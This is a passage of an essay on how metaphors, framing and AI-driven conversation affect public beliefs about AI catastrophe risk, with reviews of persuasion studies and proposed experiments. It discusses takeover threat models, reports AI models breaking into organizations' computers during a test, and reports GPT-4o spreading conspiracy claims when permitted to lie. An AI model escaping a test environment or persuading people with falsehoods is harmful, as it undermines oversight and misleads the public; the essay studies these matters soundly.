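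The story of the birds shows that a creature could be intelligent and still care about something that seems pointless to us. It can't show how often training would produce an AI like that, because the birds' desires are invented. Ball also noticed that the skeptics in these stories tend to scoff at a wiser, more alarmed character shortly before dying horribly. A skeptic could just as easily write a story in which the alarmed character turns out to be wrong. The story of the Aztecs is stronger evidence, since people really have lost to weapons they didn't know existed, but it is a single, hand-picked case.

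Readers may also draw a lesson from a metaphor that the writer didn't intend. The book compares training an AI to natural selection, which gave people a taste for sweet, energy-rich food. People then invented sucralose, which is sweet but provides no energy, an outcome nobody could have predicted from how selection works. *If Anyone Builds It Everyone Dies, a semi-outsider review* replies that selection favors reproduction, not calories. Where food is plentiful, too much sugar harms health and fertility, so a sweetener may bring people closer to what selection favors. The review accepts the general point but complains that analogies "don't tell me where to stop".

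In one of the book's images, AI companies climb a ladder in the dark. Each rung brings five times as much money as the last, but the top rung explodes and kills everyone, and nobody knows which rung that is. The image explains one premise well, because a newcomer can quickly see why companies might keep climbing even though none of them wants to die. But it assumes that there is a fatal rung. If someone thinks the chance of that is 10%, the vividness of the image is no reason to raise their estimate.

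### Humans and other species

Probably the most common alarming analogy compares AI's effect on humans to humans' effect on the animals they displaced. *Book review*, a blog post about the same book, quotes Scott Alexander's short version, in which humans replaced chimps and other animals because humans were more intelligent, so AI may eventually replace humans.

| Humans and other species | What a reader may infer about AI | Does it carry over? |
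|---|---|---|
| Ranchers shot wolves to protect cattle, not out of hatred | AI could harm people without malice | Yes, if its aims conflict with what people need |
| Animals couldn't foresee human weapons | People may not foresee how AI would defeat them | Yes, if AI becomes that much more capable |
| Evolution gave humans a drive to survive and spread | AI will have the same drive | Not automatically, though survival helps with many goals |
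| Chimps didn't design humans | People have no influence over what AI wants | No, people choose how to train it and can test the result |
| Humans took many thousands of years to spread across the world | People will have plenty of time to react | No, a computer can copy software in minutes |

People can test AI before releasing it, which chimps couldn't do with humans, and that is a reason for more hope about AI. But an AI could also copy itself overnight, which humans can't do, so the differences don't all make AI safer.

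Greater intelligence doesn't always lead to extermination either. The semi-outsider reviewer is far more intelligent than the mosquitoes in the yard and dislikes them, but doesn't spray them because the spray would also kill butterflies and fireflies. An AI with several goals might face similar tradeoffs. The reviewer admits that a superintelligence could perhaps invent a spray that kills only mosquitoes, and there is no guarantee that it would value anything that killing people would harm.

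Transformer's reviewer asked why humans keep monkeys around if intelligence is so dangerous. A commenter replied that human activity endangers more than half of all primate species. That answers the idea that monkeys are safe with us well, but a reader might wrongly infer that AI has a more than 50% chance of displacing humanity. All those species faced the same rival, humans, so they are closer to one case than to hundreds of independent ones. Using the figure this way also assumes that the rival already exists and wants the same land.

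At most, the analogy with animals helps estimate what would happen if people faced a more capable rival with its own open-ended aims. Suppose a reader puts the chance of displacement in that situation at 60%, and the chance that such an AI ever exists at 20%. The probability of displacement by this route is 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12, or 12%. A reader who uses 60% for that probability has skipped the question of whether such an AI will ever exist, which is most of the argument about AI catastrophe.

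### AI as an ordinary tool

The most common calming analogy is that AI is just a tool, like a hammer or a saw.

| Ordinary tools | What a reader may infer about AI | Does it carry over? |
|---|---|---|
| People make a hammer and decide what to use it for | People are responsible for what AI does | Largely, since companies choose what to build and release |
| A hammer has no wishes | AI can't pursue a goal | No, a chess program pursues a win without wishing for anything |
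| A factory can test a saw before selling it | Companies can test AI before releasing it | Partly, but AI can meet situations that the tests left out |
| A hammer does nothing when you put it down | AI does nothing unless someone is using it | No, an agent can work for hours unattended |
| A saw that slips injures one person | Accidents with AI will be small and separate | Not necessarily, since many copies can share one flaw |

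A reader might wrongly conclude here that AI, like a hammer, has zero chance of acting against its owner. AI systems have already done things no hammer could, as when Anthropic's models broke into real organizations' computers during a test. That doesn't make a catastrophe likely, but it does mean that the probability for hammers doesn't apply to AI.

Calling AI a "tool" also doesn't rule out a catastrophe. A nuclear weapon is a tool, and people consider it dangerous even though it has no wishes. Suppose a reader puts the chance that AI escapes human control and causes a catastrophe at 5%, and the chance that people use AI to cause one at 3%. If the reader became certain that AI would never act on its own, they should drop the 5% but keep the 3%.

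### Human-like wording

Writers often describe AI in human terms, saying that a model "thinks" or "decides". Critics worry that this leads readers to overestimate what AI can do. Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, tested this at New York University with 815 Americans, after excluding people who did badly on a reading test.

Most participants read seven or eight pages about either language models (the systems behind chatbots) or recommendation systems (which suggest what to buy or watch). A random half of these readers got a version that described AI in human terms, for example that nobody fully understands how models "think and make the decisions they do", while the other half read that nobody fully understands "the mechanisms behind them". Everyone answered questions before and after reading about who is responsible when AI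 causes harm, whether humans could lose control of it, whether it will replace human workers, how well safety tests work, and whether it is good for society.

The wording made little or no difference. Hou and colleagues compared the two versions on 13 measures using Bayes factors. A Bayes factor compares how well two hypotheses predict the data, so unlike an ordinary significance test, it can provide evidence that an effect is absent or very small. When the researchers combined the results for the two technologies, they found such evidence on 12 measures, and the other was unclear. For language models alone, though, the unclear results included the one on losing control, the measure closest to AI catastrophe.

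A separate group of 97 people read excerpts from three articles about the severe dangers of AI. Afterwards they viewed AI's effect on society more negatively and had less confidence in safety testing. The evidence that their view of AI's effect on society changed was overwhelming, with a Bayes factor of about 147,000, compared with 37 for safety testing. It was unclear whether the warnings made people more worried about losing control.

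The researchers analyzed this group only by comparing its answers before and after. This weakens the result on safety testing most, because the two surveys asked different questions about it, and some of the drop could have come from that difference. The result on AI's effect on society is stronger because both surveys asked about it in the same words.

Hou and colleagues suggest that the substance of a text may matter more than its style. This is plausible, but the experiment can't separate the effect of the dangers described from the effect of the imagery, because the warnings contained both. One excerpt compared AI to nuclear weapons and described a ticking clock.

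Human-like wording is only one kind of figurative language, and the texts tested were neutral explanations of how a technology works. The result may not apply when a whole argument depends on an analogy, as with the displaced species, or when someone reads a whole chapter about the ape god. In political experiments, messages built around a metaphor had a larger average effect than metaphorical words alone. Participants in the wording study also read the material only once. Most people have heard for years that computers think, so one article may not change how they see computers, whether or not it uses human-like wording.

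### Echoes and amplifiers

The FrameWorks Institute, an American think tank, tests ways for advocates to explain social issues. Its *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (March 2026) recommended defining AI as a computer process that finds patterns in large amounts of data and isn't conscious the way humans are. It also recommended two metaphors for bias, in which AI "echoes" society's prejudices and "amplifies" them.

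In interviews, the institute also compared AI to steroids, a telescope, a film plot, a credit score, a rigged game and a saw that cuts grooves. According to the FrameWorks Institute's methods supplement, it also tested 32 messages in three surveys of 7,867 adults between July 2022 and March 2023. Each survey had a control group that read no message.

| Message | What people agreed with | Change from control |
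|---|---|---|
| AI echoes society's biases | Biased generative AI causes harm | +1.8% (not significant) |
| AI echoes the interests of the powerful | Biased generative AI causes harm | +6.5% |
| AI amplifies society's biases | AI is unbiased | −4.0% |
| AI amplifies society's biases | Biased AI causes harm | +3.6% (marginal) |

These are modest gains in what the institute calls understanding. The metaphors may not have caused them, because the messages also explained in plain words that AI learns from biased data and can do harm. The control group read no message before answering the questions. Testing what the metaphors added would have required another group that read the same explanation without "echo" or "amplify".

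The two metaphors also imply different things about the size of the problem, because an echo is usually fainter than the original sound, while an amplifier makes a sound louder. The institute suggests using them together, and the August toolkit, FrameWorks Institute's *Communicating the Social Implications of AI* (2026), says that AI "turns up the volume" on bias. Neither metaphor can settle whether a particular system makes more biased decisions than the people it replaces, which researchers would have to measure.

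It is harder to say whether the definition makes beliefs more accurate. In a pilot, 250 people each read one of five definitions, and 21% said their understanding of AI had changed. In focus groups and interviews, people who had thought AI might take over seemed reassured to learn that it isn't conscious. The institute counts this as a success because it wants people to see AI as a technology that humans can control rather than as an existential threat.

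But the argument about AI catastrophe doesn't require consciousness. A system could take over a company's computers without feeling anything, just as a chess program can take a queen. Someone who feared AI only because they imagined a machine that resents its makers should be less afraid after reading the definition. David's fear came from a different argument, about a system that acquires money and computing power because they help with its task, so the definition gives him no reason to change his estimate. If it calms him anyway, he is no better informed, and the same would be true if a picture of a monster made him more worried.

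### Does a metaphor work better for true claims?

Scott Alexander distinguishes between symmetric and asymmetric weapons. A symmetric weapon, such as a punch, works equally well whether or not the person using it is right. An asymmetric weapon works better for people who are right. His main example is logical debate, because the side that is right should find it easier to produce good evidence and sound arguments. He counts rhetoric and storytelling as symmetric.

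Metaphors can support either side of the argument about AI risk. The same reader can find it convincing to compare humans to displaced chimps and to compare AI to a harmless hammer, although the two comparisons support opposite conclusions. Miller's critical review of a book full of parables opens with a parable of his own, about an adventurer who finds a sealed brass vessel in a ruin. People who want to mock the warnings can also cite Chicken Little and the boy who cried wolf.

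The case for metaphor is that people can't weigh an argument they don't understand. A newcomer who has never considered how a machine could harm people without hating them may understand it at once from the metaphor of the ranchers and the wolves. They can then ask whether AI would have aims that conflict with ours. If understanding helps people recognize bad arguments as well as good ones, a metaphor that adds understanding helps good arguments more than bad ones to that extent.

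Literal language doesn't always make beliefs more accurate either, since a few correct but cherry-picked temperatures can make students doubt global warming. Whether readers can identify the claim and check it matters more than whether the language is literal. A writer who uses a metaphor can make this easier by saying where the comparison stops applying.

Ranchers shot wolves to protect their cattle, not because they hated wolves. A very capable AI system could also harm people without hating them, if people got in the way of its task. But unlike the wolves, people build the system that might harm them and can test it first. The comparison doesn't show whether an AI system would have such a task, or whether tests would reveal the danger.

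This passage is less dramatic than the analogy alone and may persuade fewer people, but it gives readers the questions they need to answer before they choose a probability.

### An experiment that would measure accuracy

To find out whether metaphors make beliefs more accurate, researchers would need questions whose answers can be checked. They could ask, for example, whether an AI company will report within a year that one of its models entered an outside computer system without permission. They could randomly assign people to read a strong or weak argument about each question, written in literal or metaphorical language. A control group would read about something else, as some people in the AI Impacts poll read about music.

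Suppose companies have reported three such break-ins in six months and haven't changed how they isolate their tests. A strong argument would include those facts, and its metaphorical version would add that a dog that has jumped the same fence three times will probably jump it again if nobody raises the fence. A weak argument might be only that AI systems are getting faster, and its metaphorical version would add a comparison to a faster dog. Forecasters who disagree about AI should judge which arguments are strong before the experiment begins, without seeing the metaphors.

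Everyone would answer comprehension questions about what the argument claimed and what it left open, then give a probability for each event. After a year, the researchers would score the forecasts with the Brier rule:

Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (p − o)²

Here N is the number of forecasts, p is the stated probability, and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Zero is a perfect score, and someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25. Suppose a reader gives three events probabilities of 80%, 30% and 60%, and only the first one happens:

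[(0.8 − 1)² + (0.3 − 0)² + (0.6 − 0)²] / 3 = (0.04 + 0.09 + 0.36) / 3 = 0.163

If a metaphor had raised all three answers by 10 points, the score would have worsened to 0.22, even though an ordinary persuasion study would have counted the change as a success.

The rule also rewards honesty. A person who believes an event has probability q but states p should expect a score of (p − q)² + q(1 − q). Only the first term depends on p, and it is zero when p = q, so they do best by stating what they believe. The score combines calibration with the ability to tell likely events from unlikely ones, so the researchers should also check calibration separately.

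Half the arguments should make an event seem more likely and half should make it seem less likely. Otherwise, in a year when most of the events happened, any metaphor that raised people's estimates would appear to make them more accurate. The researchers would also need dozens of fairly unrelated questions. Recruiting another thousand readers wouldn't make up for too few questions, because they would all be forecasting the same events.

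The experiment could also test whether a metaphor is symmetric. The table shows some possible results, in percentage points, for arguments that an event will happen.

| Version | Rise after strong arguments | Rise after weak arguments | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Literal | 10 | 4 | 6 |
| Symmetric metaphor | 15 | 9 | 6 |
| Asymmetric metaphor | 15 | 3 | 12 |

Both metaphors make strong arguments more persuasive, so a study that tested only strong arguments would show the same benefit from each. But the symmetric metaphor makes weak arguments more persuasive by the same amount, while the asymmetric metaphor helps readers distinguish strong arguments from weak ones. If the asymmetric metaphor works by improving understanding, readers' comprehension scores should also rise.

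In the Forecasting Research Institute's tournament, accuracy on short-range questions had no meaningful correlation with estimates of long-term risk, so good forecasts about next year wouldn't prove that a reader is right about AI catastrophe. But researchers can compare strong and weak arguments about catastrophe without waiting for one. They could give some readers the whole argument about the off switch, and others a version that jumps from "AI is improving quickly" to "AI will kill everyone", each with and without the wolf metaphor. If the metaphor raised both groups' estimates of the risk equally, it would make readers more worried without helping them see which argument was better.

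## How can a communicator tell which failure has occurred?

After reading about the warehouse system, Anna, Ben, Carla and David might all give a pollster the same low estimate of the risk. To find out why, a communicator can ask each of them to explain the argument in their own words. Carla and David can do it, but Ben can't because he is missing a step, and Anna can't because she stopped reading. The communicator must ask further questions to tell Ben from Anna and Carla from David.

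The table shows what a communicator could expect from each of them, and from people who distrust the speaker or reject the argument on its merits. These expectations follow from the definitions of the failures, not from a validated questionnaire.

| Why they are unpersuaded | Restate the argument? | Name its weakest premise? | Recall it a week later? | Choose to read more? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
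| Complexity (Ben) | Only in part | No | In fragments | Yes, if it looks easier |
| Unfamiliarity (Carla) | Yes | No, only the conclusion seems wrong | Yes, perhaps as a curiosity | Possibly |
| Aversion (David) | Yes | Possibly, but calls the whole thing overblown | Less than they understood | No |
| Boredom (Anna) | No | No | No | Not on this subject |
| Rejection on the merits | Yes | Yes, with a reason | Yes | Yes, if it answers their objection |
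| Distrust | Yes | No, they question the speaker | Mostly who said it | Yes, from someone else |

Recall is the weakest of these signs, because people forget most of what they read anyway. A refusal to read more is also ambiguous, because someone who has studied the argument for 100 hours may turn down a pamphlet as quickly as David does. Each explanation therefore needs a test that distinguishes it from the most similar one.

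| Why they are unpersuaded | What they tend to say | Nearest rival | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complexity | "What does that have to do with the off switch?" | Boredom | Pay them to read it carefully. A bored reader can then explain it, but a confused one still can't. |
| Unfamiliarity | "That only happens in films." | Rejection on the merits | Describe a real case of an AI system breaking into computers. Carla should take the claim more seriously, but a skeptic who doubts a different premise has no reason to. |
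| Aversion | "These people always exaggerate." | Distrust | Keep the same speaker but add a realistic way to reduce the danger. A frightened person should find the warning easier to accept. |
| Boredom | "Not another article about AI." | Aversion | Change only the opening example. A bored reader keeps going, but a frightened one stops when the danger appears. |
| Rejection on the merits | "I doubt the training would fail like that." | Unfamiliarity | Ask what would change their mind. They can name evidence about a particular premise. |
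| Distrust | "They're just selling something." | Aversion | Present the same argument from a real speaker with nothing to sell. |

The test for aversion works best with a conditional question. A communicator could ask David, before and after telling him about the bill, how likely a catastrophe is if no law on AI testing passes. If his estimate rises, fear was probably lowering his first estimate, unless he takes the bill as a sign that legislators have seen a real danger.

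Researchers studying conspiracy theories have run something like the test for distrust. In an experiment with 955 people, *Dialogues with Large Language Models reduce conspiracy beliefs* found that an AI system's arguments still reduced belief in these theories when people thought the arguments came from a human. The speaker's identity seems to have mattered little in that experiment.

Even a good test will misclassify some people. Suppose 100 unpersuaded people have read the whole argument, and 30 of them didn't follow it. When asked to restate it, 27 of those 30 fail, but so do 14 of the 70 who understood it, because they are bad at explaining things. Only about two thirds of the 41 who fail are confused, and a simpler explanation wouldn't help the rest.

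### Where 100 listeners drop out

If an audience is too large to interview, a communicator can question a sample and estimate how many people drop out at each step in the chain of persuasion. In an invented example, 80 of 100 audience members listen, 48 of those understand the argument, 24 of those find the conclusion possible, and 12 of those accept it.

100 × 0.80 × 0.60 × 0.50 × 0.50 = 12

The table shows how many would accept the argument if one step improved and the others stayed the same.

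| Step | Share who pass | People lost | Accept if the share rises by 10 points | Accept if everyone passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attend | 80% | 20 | 13.5 | 15 |
| Understand | 60% | 32 | 14 | 20 |
| Find it possible | 50% | 24 | 14.4 | 24 |
| Accept | 50% | 12 | 14.4 | 24 |

Fixing either of the last two steps would get more people through the whole sequence than fixing understanding would, because each of those two steps loses half the people who reach it. This is true even though more people drop out at understanding than at any other step.

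Aiming for 24 would be a mistake, though, because some of the 12 people who found the conclusion possible but didn't accept it may have had good reasons. If six of them did, removing all fear and distrust should produce 18 acceptances, and a message that produced 24 would have led six people to abandon a reasonable judgment.

The calculation also assumes that the steps are independent, so that people whom a remedy gets past one step are as likely as everyone else to pass the next, which is often false. Suppose a livelier opening keeps 15 more people reading, but only 40% of those 15 understand the argument because they were less interested to begin with. Then 13.5 people accept it in total, compared with 14.25 if the added readers had understood it as often as the rest.

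A remedy can also do harm at a later step. Suppose a vivid story about an escaped machine raises the share of people who pay attention to 95%, but frightens people so that only 40% of those who find the conclusion possible accept it.

100 × 0.95 × 0.60 × 0.50 × 0.40 = 11.4

The story gains 15 readers but loses slightly more than that by the end. It would break even if acceptance fell only to about 42%.

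### Remedies that don't fit

A communicator who misjudges the failure may choose a remedy that does nothing or makes matters worse. Some of the mismatches in the table are only inferred from related research.

| Mismatch | Why it should fail | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| More explanation for a frightened person | David already understands the danger, so more detail gives him more to avoid | Inferred from research on avoidance and fear |
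| More fear for a confused person | Ben would worry more and still be missing a step | Inferred |
| Repetition for a bored person | Someone tired of the subject tunes out | Partly tested, but fatigue may not be the cause |
| Stories and sympathy for a person with factual reasons | They leave the person's reasons unanswered | Tested on believers in conspiracy theories |

Witte's model predicts the first mismatch, because David would still not know what anyone can do about the threat after hearing it explained. But if he is imagining a machine that hates his children, a better explanation of the argument might calm him.

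The second mismatch could look like a success. Readers in the jargon experiment thought technologies were riskier when the text was hard to follow, so a confused person may already be more worried than the argument justifies. A frightening picture could raise Ben's estimate of the risk further, and he would look persuaded in a survey.

Repetition may work better for Anna than for someone who has seen the argument twenty times. She never read it, so a second article gives her another chance to do so. For the other person, another article would make the argument more familiar but add no evidence.

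To test whether the remedy needs to match the failure, researchers would first find out why each person was unpersuaded. They could then randomly give the confused people either a clearer explanation or a realistic plan for reducing the danger, and do the same with the frightened people. Diagnosis would be worth the trouble if the explanation helped the confused people more and the plan helped the frightened people more. If the same remedy worked best for both groups, a communicator could skip the diagnosis.

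### Asking people why

A conversation lets a communicator identify someone's difficulty and respond to it straight away. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024), in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, had an AI system talk with Americans who believed a conspiracy theory. Each person described the theory and their evidence, and the AI answered that evidence over three rounds. A comparison group talked with it about something else. The conversations reduced belief by about 20%, and the effect lasted at least two months.

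In 2026 *Science* issued an expression of concern about the paper because Costello, Pennycook and Rand had found errors in its dataset and in how they had screened participants. Their corrected data, posted that September, cover 2,044 believers and still show a reduction of about 20%. According to Retraction Watch's *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*, the political scientist Brendan Nyhan and his students have also reproduced the results in two independent experiments.

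In *Just the Facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) investigated why the conversations worked by changing one feature at a time. Their experiment involved 1,290 believers, who were on average about 82% confident in their theory at the start.

| Version of the conversation | Average fall in belief (points out of 100) |
|---|---|
| The AI argued with facts, as in the original study | 10.9 |
| The AI tried to inform people, not persuade them | 11.6 |
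| The AI kept its replies short | 13.8 |
| People knew beforehand that the AI would try to change their minds | 9.1 |
| The researchers presented the conversation as a debate | 11.9 |
| The AI tried to persuade without facts or reasoning | 3.8 |

Only the last version, in which the AI said that the theory was false and then relied on stories, analogies and appeals to feeling, did clearly worse. The experiment could easily have missed differences of less than six points, so the other features may matter a little. In a second experiment, with 903 people, a single message that answered the person's own reasons had about 79% of the effect of a whole conversation.

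The believers in these experiments could explain their beliefs, which makes them most like a skeptic with a mistaken objection. Afterwards, people who hadn't changed their minds complained that the AI's answers lacked depth or evidence, or that it was biased. The first two complaints suggest rejection on the merits and the last suggests distrust, so asking people why they weren't persuaded can separate some of the cases in the diagnostic table. Asking may not work with David, who would rather not have the conversation.

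Knowing someone's reasons in advance may not make an argument much more persuasive. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), AI systems discussed 707 political issues with 76,977 British adults. Some systems received personal information beforehand, such as the person's opinion and their explanation of it, which added less than one percentage point to the change in attitudes. But systems without this information could still respond to whatever the person said.

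Those conversations were 41% to 52% more persuasive than a fixed 200-word message. In the conspiracy experiment, a conversation was only about 27% more effective than a single message tailored to the person. The gap may be smaller because tailoring provides some of the benefit of a conversation, though the subjects and the messages also differed in other ways.

### Supplying more information

An AI system can also persuade people without working out what their difficulty is. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), AI systems competed with human experts to change British adults' views on ten policy questions. The AI systems moved attitudes 4.6 points further than elite debaters did, four of whom were world champions, and 5.9 points further than professional canvassers did.

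The AI's main advantage was that it supplied more information. It wrote an average of 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited the AI to human speed and length, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37 and did no better than debaters who had practiced against it.

Hackenburg and colleagues couldn't establish why making more claims is more persuasive. Each claim might add a little, or a long list might just look impressive. A longer list is also more likely to include the one argument a particular person needs. If each claim had an independent 5% chance of being that argument, a list of ten would have about a 40% chance of including it.

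12 claims: 1 − 0.95¹² = 0.46

37 claims: 1 − 0.95³⁷ = 0.85

If this explanation is right, the AI makes many claims because it doesn't know which one the person needs. A human who asked Ben where he got lost could give him the missing step and leave out the other 36 claims.

When the researchers contacted people again five to ten months later, the effect of talking to an AI had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The effect of talking to a human had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4, which is too small to distinguish from zero.

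The researchers also paid people to take part, so these experiments largely skip the step at which Anna drops out. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, argues that getting people's attention is harder than persuading them once they are listening. In the example with 100 listeners, 15% of those who attended accepted the argument. Suppose a conversation doubled that to 30%, but only 10 of the 100 were willing to have one. Three people would then accept the argument, compared with 12 after the ordinary message.

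### Agreement at the cost of accuracy

In the 2025 experiments on political issues, the methods that made AI more persuasive also tended to make it less accurate. Telling a system to focus on facts and evidence made it 27% more persuasive than simply telling it to persuade. But under that instruction, only 62% of the claims from one version of GPT-4o were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that the most persuasive combination of methods would move attitudes by 15.9 points, compared with 9.4 for the average combination. About 30% of the claims would be inaccurate, compared with 16% for the average combination.

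The false claims don't seem to have been what persuaded people. When the researchers told one model to use made-up information, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. A communicator may therefore be able to remove the errors without becoming much less persuasive.

A communicator can't rely on listeners to notice the errors. In the 2026 contest with human experts, the share of a speaker's claims that were false barely correlated (0.05) with whether people thought the speaker had lied or made things up. Accurate and inaccurate claims both made people feel they had learned a lot.

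Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, tested whether conversation favors the truth. They recruited people who were unsure about a conspiracy theory and randomly assigned an AI to argue for it or against it. When GPT-4o was allowed to lie, it raised belief by 11.9 points when arguing for the theory and lowered it by 12.9 when arguing against it. When GPT-4o was instructed to make only accurate claims, it raised belief by only 4.6 points but still lowered it by 11.0. In Scott Alexander's terms, conversation was close to a symmetric weapon when the AI could lie, and requiring accuracy made it more asymmetric.

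Even under the rule, the AI could mislead people by selecting true facts and leaving out their context. The same could happen in a conversation about AI catastrophe. For example, Anthropic's models did break into the systems of three organizations, but someone who never hears that a human mistake had left the test connected to the internet may conclude that the models escaped on their own.

An AI system that searched the web judged about nine in ten of the conspiracy theories in those experiments to be false, so people who became less confident in them usually became more accurate. Nobody can check an estimate of AI catastrophe that way. If an AI system can move people towards whichever answer its operator chooses, moving someone towards an answer is no evidence that the answer is right. A communicator who keeps whichever version of an argument wins the most agreement may also be choosing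 the one with the most errors.

Anyone who wants listeners to form calibrated beliefs could check every claim before using it, include the strongest objections, and ask listeners to restate both sides before they give a probability. Some listeners will then lower their estimates. The communicator could also ask them about an argument they haven't heard before, because agreeing with an AI doesn't show that someone has become a better judge of evidence. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025) found that conversations with an AI made people believe less misinformation but gave them no lasting skill at recognizing it.
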